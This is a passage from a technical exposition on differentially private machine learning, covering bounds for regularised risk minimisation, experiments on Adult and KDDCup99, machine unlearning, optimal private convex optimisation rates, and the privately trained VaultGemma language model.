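$$F(\tilde w) - F(u) = \big[F_\lambda(\tilde w) - F_\lambda(w_\lambda)\big] + \big[F_\lambda(w_\lambda) - F_\lambda(u)\big] + \frac\lambda2\|u\|^2 - \frac\lambda2\|\tilde w\|^2.$$

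The second bracket is never positive, because $w_\lambda$ is the minimiser, and the last term is never positive either. Dropping both leaves the excess of the penalised population risk plus the bias $\frac\lambda2\|u\|^2$.

A theorem by Sridharan, Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *Fast Rates for Regularized Objectives*, controls that excess. It applies to a convex loss of a linear score plus a fixed penalty, where the penalised population risk is $\lambda$-strongly convex. Let $L$ be the loss's slope in the score times the largest input length, and let $F_{S,\lambda}$ be the penalised empirical risk. For any $a > 0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ satisfies

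$$F_\lambda(w) - F_\lambda(w_\lambda) \;\le\; (1+a)\big[F_{S,\lambda}(w) - F_{S,\lambda}(\hat w_\lambda)\big] + \frac{8(1+1/a)L^2\,(32 + \log(1/\delta))}{\lambda n}.$$

Setting $a = 1$ gives the factor of two mentioned earlier for penalised linear predictors. The inequality holds for all vectors at once, so it still applies after an algorithm adds random noise to a vector.

The proof of this theorem uses uniform convergence on small balls rather than stability, and it needs the score to be linear. By strong convexity, every vector with penalised excess risk $r$ lies within $\sqrt{2r/\lambda}$ of $w_\lambda$. Over a ball of that radius, linear predictors have sampling errors of order $L\sqrt{r/(\lambda n)}$, and the penalty adds none because it does not depend on the data. When $r$ is much larger than $L^2/(\lambda n)$, the sampling error is small compared with $r$, so a vector that does badly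 on new data must also do badly on the training data.

This argument does not work for the missing-data problem, because uniform convergence fails there even near the optimum. Therefore, no inequality of this form can hold there, and the sample-size conditions of Chaudhuri and colleagues do not extend to general convex losses. The three-term bound does extend to them, since it uses only the Lipschitz condition and the distance lemma.

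For linear predictors, the fast rate of $1/n$ improves on the usual uniform convergence bound, which has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. Sridharan and colleagues compare the two for support vector machines. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the excess risk shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ under the fast rate, but only like $n^{-1/3}$ under the usual bound. The fast rate applies to the penalised risk at a fixed $\lambda$, and the unpenalised loss need not follow it. In a simulation with 300 measurements and $\lambda = 0.8$, the penalised risk approached its limit at roughly $1/n$, while the unpenalised loss did so at roughly $1/\sqrt n$.

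The constants are again large. With $a = L = B = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and no privacy noise, the bound on excess risk is about $34/\sqrt n$, or 0.11 for 100,000 examples.

For output perturbation, Chaudhuri and colleagues set $\lambda = \tau/B^2$. The noise then raises the penalised empirical risk by an amount of order $c\,B^4d^2\log^2(d/\delta)/(n^2\tau^2\varepsilon^2)$ when $\tau$ is small. Requiring this increase to be at most $\tau$ and solving for $n$ gives the exponent $3/2$ on $1/\tau$ in the table.

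### Experiments on incomes and network attacks

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested both methods on two datasets. Adult contains demographic records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 a year. They used records of 45,220 people, with 105 features each. KDDCup99 describes network connections, some of which are denial-of-service attacks. They used 70,000 connections, with 119 features each. Always predicting the more common label gives an error of about 25 per cent on Adult and 19 per cent on KDDCup99.

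The table shows test errors in per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with the best penalty weight for each method in brackets. Where several weights tie, the table gives the largest. The support vector machines use a smoothed hinge loss because the privacy proofs require a differentiable loss.

| Data and classifier | No privacy | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 15.3 ($10^{-7}$) | 24.0 ($10^{-2}$) | 21.6 ($10^{-2.5}$) |
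| Adult, support vector machine | 15.2 ($10^{-7}$) | 23.8 ($10^{-2}$) | 20.5 ($10^{-2.5}$) |
| KDDCup99, logistic regression | 0.16 ($10^{-7}$) | 3.04 ($10^{-2}$) | 1.13 ($10^{-2.5}$) |
| KDDCup99, support vector machine | 0.13 ($10^{-5}$) | 0.92 ($10^{-2}$) | 0.64 ($10^{-2}$) |

Objective perturbation did better than output perturbation every time. On the Adult dataset, output perturbation barely beat the trivial classifier. Requiring privacy raised the best penalty weight by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000, compared with a factor of seven in the worked example. With the non-private weight of $10^{-7}$, logistic regression with output perturbation had an error of 53 per cent, worse than tossing a coin.

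The same experiment measured non-private logistic regression at every penalty weight, so we can separate the effect of the penalty from that of the noise. On Adult, raising the weight from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$ without any noise increased the error from 15.3 to 23.2 per cent. The noise in output perturbation then added only 0.7 points. For objective perturbation, the penalty added 3.6 points and the noise 2.7. As in the three-term bound, much of the error added by privacy comes from the stronger penalty, which makes the learner fit the data less closely.

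Further tests on KDDCup99 used training sets of 60,000 to 120,000 connections. The private methods usually improved with more data, while the error of the non-private methods stayed level.

### Frequent errors in the analysis

Underestimating the sensitivity is worse than having a loose accuracy bound, because underestimating it leads the hospital to add too little noise and provide less privacy than it promises.

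Applying a theorem about strongly convex losses to the penalised loss understates the theorem's sensitivity bound if $L$ is used instead of $L + \lambda B$. In the worked example $\lambda B$ is 0.0465, so the error is about 5 per cent. With 1,000 records instead of 100,000, the error would be 46 per cent. The direct proof of the $2L/(\lambda n)$ bound for regularised ERM avoids this problem. Zhang, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2022), in *Bring Your Own Algorithm for Optimal Differentially Private Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, state the two results separately and stress that the regularised version does not need a Lipschitz penalty.

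Another mistake is to assume that the optimiser returns the exact minimiser. In the worked example $\Delta$ is 0.00043, but a solver that stops when the penalised risk is within $10^{-6}$ of its minimum can return a point 0.0066 from the minimiser. This error can occur on each sample, so the provable sensitivity is about 30 times $\Delta$. Zhang, Thekumparampil and colleagues require an output within $L/(\lambda n)$ of the exact minimiser and double the noise. In the example, meeting that requirement means bringing the penalised risk within about $10^{-9}$ of its minimum.

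A randomised solver must also achieve this accuracy with very high probability, because each failure could expose a record. If we know only the solver's expected error, Markov's inequality can bound the probability of failure, but at $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 10^{-6}$ the expected error would have to be below about $10^{-22}$, which is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to resolve. A deterministic solver with guaranteed accuracy is safer. Inexact solutions are an even bigger problem for objective perturbation, because its privacy proof assumes a gradient of exactly zero.

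Tuning $\lambda$ on the private records also invalidates the sensitivity bound, and the chosen value can reveal information about those records. The best penalties in the table of experiments came from comparing test errors in this way, so the figures show the trade-off at a well-chosen $\lambda$, without an end-to-end privacy guarantee.

Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest either tuning $\lambda$ on public data from the same distribution or selecting it privately. To select it privately, they split the sample into $m+1$ parts and train a private classifier with a different $\lambda$ on each of the first $m$. They count each classifier's mistakes $z_i$ on the last part and release classifier $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon z_i/2}$. Each record belongs to only one part, so the whole procedure is still $\varepsilon$-private. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen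 classifier makes at most $2\log(m/\delta)/\varepsilon$ more mistakes than the best one. For five candidates, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 124 mistakes, or half a percentage point on 25,000 validation records. Splitting the data reduces accuracy more, because each classifier trains on only a sixth of the data if the parts are equal. Chaudhuri and colleagues judged Adult too small for this and used the procedure only on KDDCup99.

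Measuring the sensitivity cannot replace bounding it, because differential privacy takes the worst case over all pairs of samples, and trying some of them gives only a lower bound on $\Delta$. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) reports tests on penalised logistic regression that used measured sensitivities because worst-case bounds are intractable in most experiments.

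### Deleting records after training

Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people the right to have their data erased. If Ann asks a hospital to erase her data, the hospital can delete her record, but the fitted model may still reflect it. Machine unlearning means updating the model so that it is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without the deleted records.

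Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, require the updated model to be nearly indistinguishable from what the unlearning algorithm would return if the deleted records had never been in the sample and nobody had asked for a deletion. They use the inequality from differential privacy to define "nearly indistinguishable". Their deletion capacity is the largest number $m$ of records that the algorithm can remove while the expected excess risk stays below 0.01, even if an adversary chooses the records.

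An adversary can make the learner less accurate by choosing which records to delete. Suppose 10,000 coin tosses contain 5,000 ones and the learner estimates the mean. If 1,000 people whose toss was a one ask for deletion, the mean of the remaining data falls from 0.5 to 0.444. Retraining on the remaining data is perfect unlearning, but it gives this shifted estimate, which is less accurate on new tosses. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no algorithm can delete more than a fixed fraction of the sample and stay accurate, even with access to all the remaining records.

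A private model offers one way to handle deletion, since noise that hides any $m$ records leaves nothing to update. The distance bound scales with the number of replaced records, so replacing $m$ of them moves the minimiser by up to $2Lm/(\lambda n)$, and the noise must grow accordingly. According to Sekhari and colleagues, private learning can delete up to order $n/\sqrt d$ records, ignoring logarithms. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, settled the exact dependence for convex Lipschitz losses. Any algorithm that stores nothing but the model has a capacity of order

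$$\frac{n\varepsilon\alpha}{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta_{\text{priv}})}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted excess risk. With $n = 100{,}000$, $d = 100$, $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 10^{-6}$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is about 27 records before constants.

Sekhari and colleagues raised the deletion capacity to order $n/d^{1/4}$ with an algorithm that uses stored summary statistics and the deleted records. It takes one Newton step, using the curvature of the empirical risk to estimate the minimiser without the $m$ deleted records. The noise then has to mask only the error in this estimate, which is of order $(m/n)^2$, rather than the minimiser's whole movement, which is of order $m/n$.

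*Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, 2026) compares the resulting sums. The rates below are for $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 0$ and omit constants and logarithms. The last column uses $n = 100{,}000$, $d = 100$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $m = 1{,}000$.

| Method | Excess risk | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Private learning | $\frac1n + \frac{d^2m^2}{\varepsilon^2n^2}$ | 1.0 |
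| Newton step | $\frac1n + \left(\frac mn\right)^2 + \frac{d^2m^4}{\varepsilon^2n^4}$ | 0.00021 |
| Retraining from scratch | $\frac1n + \left(\frac mn\right)^2$ | 0.00011 |
| Best possible | $\frac1n + \left(\frac mn\right)^2e^{-2\varepsilon/(d+2)}$ | 0.00011 |

The sums combine sampling error, the shift caused by losing data, and noise, much as the three-term bound does. Retraining needs no noise and has a capacity of order $n\sqrt\alpha$, which does not depend on the dimension. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) claimed this capacity for a less compute-intensive method that starts from the old model and optimises on the remaining data. Regehr and colleagues found an error in its accuracy analysis, but their corrected rate gives the same capacity.

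They also proved that no unlearning algorithm can improve on the last row by more than a factor that depends on the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. Retraining is therefore essentially optimal unless $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $d$, in which case their own algorithm can do better. Without a deletion request, this algorithm usually returns a point near the minimiser, but occasionally returns one from a wider ball that contains every minimiser the full data might have had. After a request, it can return a point near the full-data minimiser, because the same point could have come from the wider ball. In 100 dimensions, even $\varepsilon = 100$ reduces the deletion penalty only by a factor of seven, and the definition then allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{100}$.

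This algorithm and retraining both need the original data, which a hospital may not want or be allowed to keep. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study unlearning with only the model and the records to delete. They show that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. For example, the samples $\{0, 1, 5, 9, 10\}$ and $\{0, 4, 5, 9, 10\}$ both have median 5. After deleting 9 and 10, the medians are 1 and 4, and the original median is not enough to tell which is right. A model that must support arbitrary deletions may therefore have to retain more information about its training data than an ordinarily trained model would.

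Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, relax the unlearning requirement by protecting deleted records only against an attacker who sees what the system has stored, not one who knows all the remaining data. A learner that stores fewer records then has less to protect, so their algorithm for linear classification trains on a selected part of the sample.

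## What is the smallest accuracy cost of privacy?

For 100,000 patients with 100 measurements each, the bound on excess risk for regularised ERM with output perturbation was 0.0465, more than seven times the bound without privacy. Most of that increase is avoidable. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, showed that the best guarantee a private learner can give for all bounded, convex, Lipschitz problems is of order

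$$LB\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta_{\text{priv}})}}{\varepsilon n}\right),$$

up to factors logarithmic in $1/\delta_{\text{priv}}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 10^{-6}$ and $L = B = 1$, the sampling term is 0.0032 and the privacy term 0.0004, which makes about 0.0035 in total. These figures leave out constants. Without its constants, the output perturbation bound is about 0.02.

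The privacy term is smaller than the sampling term when $n$ exceeds $d\log(1/\delta_{\text{priv}})/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 1,400 patients here, or 140,000 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$. As $n$ grows further, the privacy term makes up less and less of the bound, because it shrinks like $1/n$ while the sampling term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The output perturbation bound shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, as the non-private bound does, so it stays about seven times as large as the non-private bound however much data the hospital collects.

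### Where earlier proofs lost a factor

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization: Efficient Algorithms and Tight Error Bounds* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) had already shown that gradient descent with added noise has an excess empirical risk of order $LB\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no private algorithm can do better. The difficulty was in extending this result to population risk.

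The uniform convergence error over the ball is $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the worst case, by Feldman's 2016 lower bound. This is 0.03 for the hospital, but the bound is useless when there are as many dimensions as examples.

Regularisation does better but also loses a factor. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, a private algorithm can bring the penalised empirical risk within order $L^2d/(\lambda n^2\varepsilon^2)$ of its minimum, ignoring logarithms. However, the stability theorem is about the exact minimiser, and all the proof knows about the private vector is how far it can be from there. By strong convexity that distance is of order $L\sqrt d/(\lambda n\varepsilon)$, so the population risk may rise by

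$$L \cdot \frac{L\sqrt d}{\lambda n\varepsilon} = \frac{L^2\sqrt d}{\lambda n\varepsilon}.$$

This is the same as the noise term of output perturbation. Balancing it against the bias gives $LB\,d^{1/4}/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$, so a much better algorithm has the same guarantee as output perturbation. When $d = n = 100{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee is about 0.06, compared with 0.006 for the optimal rate without its logarithm. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta left the correct dependence on $d$ as an open problem.

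### Noisy gradient descent

Bassily and colleagues solved it by bounding the stability of the noisy algorithm directly, without going through the minimiser. At each step the algorithm draws a batch of $m$ records at random, averages their gradients, adds a vector $G_t$ of independent normal noise, and takes a step of size $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = \Pi_W\left(w_t - \eta\left(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \nabla f(w_t; z_{i_j}) + G_t\right)\right).$$

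Here $\Pi_W$ moves a point to the nearest point of $W$. After $T$ steps the algorithm returns the average of the vectors along the path. Each coordinate of the noise has variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{8TL^2\log(1/\delta_{\text{priv}})}{n^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The variance grows with $T$ because every step gives an attacker another noisy measurement that may involve Ann's record. Choosing the batches at random helps hide her record because the attacker does not know which steps used it.

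To bound the stability, we compare two runs on samples that differ in one record, with the same batch positions and the same noise vectors. The noise cancels in the difference between the runs, and the argument for ordinary gradient steps applies unchanged. For a smooth loss with $\eta \le 2/\beta$ this gives $\gamma \le L^2\eta T/n$, so the noise does not worsen stability at all. Adding the empirical error bounds the expected excess risk by

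$$\underbrace{\frac{B^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta L^2}{2}}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{\frac{8\eta T L^2 d\log(1/\delta_{\text{priv}})}{n^2\varepsilon^2}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{L^2\eta T}{n}}_{\text{instability}}.$$

The theorem sets $\eta = B/(L\sqrt T)$ and takes $T$ to be the smaller of $n/8$ and $\varepsilon^2n^2/(32d\log(1/\delta_{\text{priv}}))$. It assumes $\delta_{\text{priv}} \le 1/n^2$, so the table uses $10^{-10}$. The hospital then takes 12,500 steps with batches of about 447 patients.

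| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | 0.0089 |
| Noise | 0.0002 |
| Instability | 0.0011 |
| Total | 0.0103 |

Output perturbation adds all its noise after the last step. Its bound is 0.053 at this $\delta_{\text{priv}}$, and nearly half of that comes from the noise. Noise added during training does much less harm because later steps can correct for it. Its direct effects average to zero, and what remains is proportional to its squared length times the small step size.

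(The theorem as stated has a round constant of 10, which makes the bound 0.032.) The improvement disappears for the hospital's logistic loss, which is so smooth that output perturbation already has a bound of about 0.009. For a loss with $\beta = 100$, the bounds are 0.010 and 0.053.

The run evaluates 5.6 million gradients, equivalent to 56 passes over the data. A single pass of this algorithm would be too inaccurate because each step needs a lot of noise. The proof therefore uses uniform stability instead of the classical one-pass analysis.

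Losses with corners need one more device. Bassily and colleagues replace each loss $f$ with its Moreau envelope,

$$f_\beta(w) = \min_{v \in W}\left(f(v) + \frac\beta2\|w - v\|^2\right),$$

which is $\beta$-smooth and at most $L^2/(2\beta)$ below $f$. For $|w|$, it rounds off the corner at zero and leaves the sides straight. If $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt n$, the smoothing error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, which does not change the rate.

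They also show that objective perturbation reaches the optimal rate when each loss curves along only one direction, as the logistic loss does. The penalty it needs for privacy also makes it stable. So regularised ERM can be optimal under privacy, provided the noise goes into the objective.

### Localisation

Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, made output perturbation itself optimal by repeating it. Each phase only has to narrow down where a good vector lies, so the early phases can tolerate a lot of noise. In the version that uses regularised ERM, phase $i$ works as follows:

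1. Take $n_i = n/2^i$ records that no earlier phase has used.
2. Find the vector $\tilde w_i$ that minimises the average loss on them plus $\frac{\lambda_i}{2}\|w - w_{i-1}\|^2$. The penalty now pulls towards the previous phase's output instead of the origin, and $\lambda_i$ is eight times $\lambda_{i-1}$.
3. Set $w_i = \tilde w_i + \xi_i$, where $\xi_i$ is normal noise matched to the sensitivity $2L/(\lambda_i n_i)$. This sensitivity is a quarter of the previous one.

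Since each record enters only one phase, every phase can use the full privacy budget $\varepsilon$.

The accuracy proof uses $\tilde w_{i-1}$, the previous solution before noise, as the comparison vector for phase $i$. The usual bound for regularised ERM then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[F(\tilde w_i) - F(\tilde w_{i-1})] \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_i}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\xi_{i-1}\|^2 + \frac{2L^2}{\lambda_i n_i}.$$

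A single round of output perturbation adds $L$ times the length of its noise to the excess risk bound. Here, the noise from one phase adds only $\lambda_i/2$ times its squared length in the next phase, which is far less. This term halves with every phase because $\lambda_i$ grows eightfold while the squared length falls sixteenfold. Only the last noise vector, which is tiny, still adds $L$ times its length.

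The table applies this to the hospital, with $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 10^{-6}$ and the same noise formula as for a single round of output perturbation.

| Phase | Records | $\lambda_i$ | Typical length of noise | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.0134 | 0.159 | 0.0097 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 0.107 | 0.040 | 0.0021 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 0.86 | 0.010 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 6.8 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 |

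The noise in phase 1 could raise the risk by 0.159 if the hospital published $w_1$. Because phase 2 starts from $w_1$, this noise adds only 0.0013. After eight phases, the noise has a length of about 0.00001 and the total bound is 0.0134, compared with 0.0465 for a single round.

When the losses are not smooth, solving the regularised problems accurately enough takes on the order of $n^2$ gradients. For smooth losses, Feldman and colleagues replace each regularised problem with one pass of SGD over that phase's records. A pass with step size $\eta_i$ has sensitivity at most $2L\eta_i$, so dividing the step size by four in each phase has the same effect as the growing penalty. The passes use $n/2 + n/4 + \cdots < n$ gradients, which makes private learning as fast as ordinary one-pass SGD. The argument works for $\beta$ up to order $\sqrt n$. Zhang, Thekumparampil and colleagues removed this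 limit by solving the regularised problems instead, using faster methods that take nearly linear time.

Feldman and colleagues also give a one-pass algorithm whose batches grow towards the end. The noise added in later steps helps to hide records used early on. The last few records have little noise added after them, so the algorithm uses larger batches there to dilute each one's influence. The privacy guarantee covers only the final vector. Publishing the average of the vectors along the path, which many analyses of SGD use as the output, can reveal much more.

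If the losses are already $\lambda$-strongly convex, the optimal rate is of order $L^2/(\lambda n) + L^2d\log(1/\delta_{\text{priv}})/(\lambda\varepsilon^2n^2)$. One can achieve this rate by running a private convex algorithm about $\log\log n$ times, starting each run from the previous output.

### Why no private learner can do better

The sampling term applies to every learner, private or not. For the privacy term, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta use linear losses, $f(w; z) = -\langle w, z\rangle$, on the unit ball, where each coordinate of $z$ is $\pm 1/\sqrt d$. The best $w$ points in the direction of the average record, so a learner with a small excess risk approximately reveals the averages of $d$ yes-or-no attributes.

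Mark Bun, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan showed that releasing too many accurate averages exposes someone in the data. Their proof uses fingerprinting codes, which were invented to trace pirated copies back to the customers who leaked them. With fewer than about $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ records, every private algorithm makes a constant error on some dataset. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta extend this to larger datasets of $n$ records by padding the hard dataset with pairs of opposite vectors. Each pair cancels in the sum, so the error in the average shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$, to about $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n)$.

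That bound concerns empirical risk. Bassily and colleagues extend it to population risk by resampling from a fixed dataset, a technique that also proves the main converse lemma on learnability. Under this resampling, a guarantee for population risk implies one for empirical risk. Drawing a record several times weakens its privacy protection, but a record very rarely appears more than about $4\log(2/\delta_{\text{priv}})$ times, so the lower bound is weaker by only a logarithmic factor.

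### When the dimension drops out

For losses that depend on $w$ only through a linear score, as in logistic regression and other generalised linear models, the inequality of Sridharan and colleagues turns a private bound on penalised empirical risk into one on population risk without the square root that would weaken it. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta used this inequality in 2014 to reach the non-private rate for these losses, provided that $n$ is much larger than $d/\varepsilon^2$. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) uses it to bound the population risk of a private gradient method.

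The lower bound still depends on $d$ when the loss depends only on a linear score, because the losses in its proof have this form. But the lower bound also assumes that the learner must return a vector inside the ball. If the hospital may publish a vector outside the ball, it can skip the final projection in output perturbation. As before, the noise affects a patient's loss only through the score, so the expected loss rises by at most about $0.8L\sigma$, compared with $L\sigma\sqrt d$ in the general bound. With $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 10^{-6}$ and the best penalty, the excess risk is at most 0.0145 in any number of dimensions. In a million dimensions, the privacy term of the general rate is 0.037 even with its constant omitted. The argument requires the loss to be Lipschitz in the score everywhere, as the logistic and hinge losses are.

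### Pure privacy and heavy tails

If $\delta_{\text{priv}}$ must be 0, the optimal rate becomes $LB(1/\sqrt n + d/(\varepsilon n))$. Earlier algorithms came within logarithmic factors of this rate, and *Differentially Private Sampling from Rashomon Sets, and the Universality of Langevin Diffusion* (Ganesh, Thakurta and Upadhyay, 2023) removed those factors. Its learner adds a small penalty to the loss, then draws $w$ at random with density proportional to $e^{-bF_S(w)}$, where $b$ is of order $\varepsilon n$, so vectors with low empirical risk are more likely.

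They show that this draw is stable by treating it as the long-run outcome of Langevin diffusion, the limit of noisy gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. Two diffusions with the same noise stay close, as two runs of SGD do, and the bound does not worsen with time, so it also holds for the long-run outcome. For the hospital, the rate is 0.0042 ignoring constants, not much above 0.0035. With 10,000 measurements per patient, the privacy term is 0.1 under pure privacy but 0.0037 when $\delta_{\text{priv}} = 10^{-6}$.

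All these results assume a limit $L$ on the steepness of every loss, which rules out the hospital's cost estimate under squared loss. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, assumes only that the largest gradient of a random example has a finite $k$-th moment, at most $G_k^k$. If $W$ has diameter $D$, the optimal excess risk under pure privacy is then of order

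$$G_kD\left(\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{n\varepsilon}\right)^{1-1/k} + G_2D\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, up to a logarithmic factor. With the hospital's $n$, $d$ and $\varepsilon$, and without constants or the confidence factor, the privacy term is 0.032 for $k = 2$, 0.0056 for $k = 4$ and 0.001 for bounded gradients. Heavy tails therefore make privacy much more expensive, while the sampling term needs only a second moment.

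The usual remedy for steep losses is to clip long gradients and add noise at every step, but under pure privacy the cost of many steps adds up too quickly. Lowy replaces each loss with

$$f_C(w; z) = \inf_{y \in W}\big[f(y; z) + C\|w - y\|\big],$$

which is convex and never steeper than $C$. A lower $C$ reduces the noise but distorts the losses more, and the distortion is proportional to the size of the region searched. The algorithm therefore uses output perturbation to find a smaller region, rebuilds the capped losses there and repeats. For $k = 2$, ignoring constants, a region 1,000 times too wide shrinks to 10 times too wide in one round and to about twice in the next. This solves one regularised problem, and an outer series of phases with growing $\lambda$ controls the population risk, as in localisation. The whole procedure runs in polynomial time with high probability.

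A patient may also contribute many records, and ordinary differential privacy protects only one of them. *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (Lowy, 2026) determines the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the guarantee must cover all of one person's records. The algorithm needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ people, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

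### The price of corners

For losses with corners, the remaining question is computing time. The table gives the number of gradients needed to reach the optimal rate, ignoring constants and logarithms, and its value for $n = 100{,}000$ and $d = 100$. The 2021 counts come from the survey by Zhang, Thekumparampil and colleagues, and the 2023 count comes from *Private Geometric Median in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025).

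| Year | Gradients | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $n^{4.5}$ | $3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 2020 | $n^2$ | $10^{10}$ |
| 2021 | $\min\{n^{3/2},\; n^2/\sqrt d\}$ | $3 \times 10^7$ |
| 2021 | $\min\{n^{5/4}d^{1/8},\; n^{3/2}/d^{1/8}\}$ | $3 \times 10^6$ |
| 2023 | $n$, if $d$ is at most of order $\sqrt n$ | $10^5$ |

The hospital's problem has at most $\sqrt n = 316$ dimensions, so the last method applies to it. For problems with more than $\sqrt n$ dimensions, the only nearly linear-time methods known in 2025 were for smooth losses and for special cases such as linear scores.

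### A language model trained with privacy

Noisy gradient descent can also train neural networks, since its privacy proof doesn't need convexity. Clipping each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length replaces the Lipschitz condition. *VaultGemma* (Google's VaultGemma Team, 2025) used this method to train a language model with a billion parameters from scratch. The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta_{\text{priv}} \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

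The table compares its percentage scores with those of two non-private models: Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
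| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 by margins ranging from 3 points on social situations to 29 on factual recall. Privacy could plausibly hurt recall most, because many facts appear in only a few sequences and the guarantee limits what the model can learn from each. But some of the difference has other causes, because VaultGemma uses the training data and older recipe of Gemma 2.

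The optimal convex rate would not predict a large loss of accuracy from privacy. The training data contain about 12.7 billion sequences (13 trillion tokens), which exceeds $d\log(1/\delta_{\text{priv}})/\varepsilon^2$, about 5.7 billion, so the privacy term would be only two thirds of the sampling term. However, the theorem assumes convex losses and enough computation to reach the optimal rate, and a language model trained on a fixed budget satisfies neither assumption.

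Training with this noise takes a lot of computation because the batches must be large. At each of the 100,000 steps, the noise is about 4 per cent as long as the longest possible average clipped gradient. Keeping the noise this small requires batches of about 518,000 sequences. With batches of 5,000, the noise would be almost four times as long as the longest possible average gradient.

The team found no memorised text in the private model. They gave it 50-token openings from about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. All the earlier, non-private Gemma models they tested did so at a detectable rate. The formal guarantee is narrower than "no memorisation", because it treats repeated sequences as separate records. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee weakens to $\varepsilon = 14$ for a text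 that appears in seven sequences.

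## Does privacy itself guarantee generalisation?

The previous two sections showed how adding noise matched to its sensitivity makes a stable rule private. Conversely, every differentially private rule is stable, so it generalises on average even if nobody has worked out its sensitivity. The strength of this guarantee depends on $\varepsilon$.

### From privacy to stability

Let $A$ be $(\varepsilon, \delta_{\text{priv}})$-private and let the loss lie between 0 and $M$. Fix two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record, and a test example $z$. For each threshold $t$, the vectors $w$ with $f(w;z) > t$ form a set of outputs, to which the definition of privacy applies. The mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral over $t$ of the probability that it exceeds $t$, so

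$$\mathbb{E}f(A(S);z) \;\le\; \int_0^M \Big(e^{\varepsilon}P\big(f(A(S');z) > t\big) + \delta_{\text{priv}}\Big)\,dt \;=\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}f(A(S');z) + \delta_{\text{priv}}M.$$

The expectations are over the rule's own randomness. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}f(A(S');z)$, which is at most $M$, and then exchanging the two samples gives

$$\gamma \;\le\; (e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta_{\text{priv}})\,M.$$

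By the replace-one identity, the expected generalisation gap has the same bound. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) call this connection folklore.

With a negligible $\delta_{\text{priv}}$, the bound is $0.105M$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it is $1.72M$, which is useless because two losses cannot differ by more than $M$. Part of the weakness comes from the proof. Applying the definition to the complement of each set as well improves the bound to $M(e^\varepsilon - 1 + 2\delta_{\text{priv}})/(e^\varepsilon + 1)$, which gives $0.05M$ and $0.46M$ respectively. But the improved bound still does not decrease as the learner gets more data.

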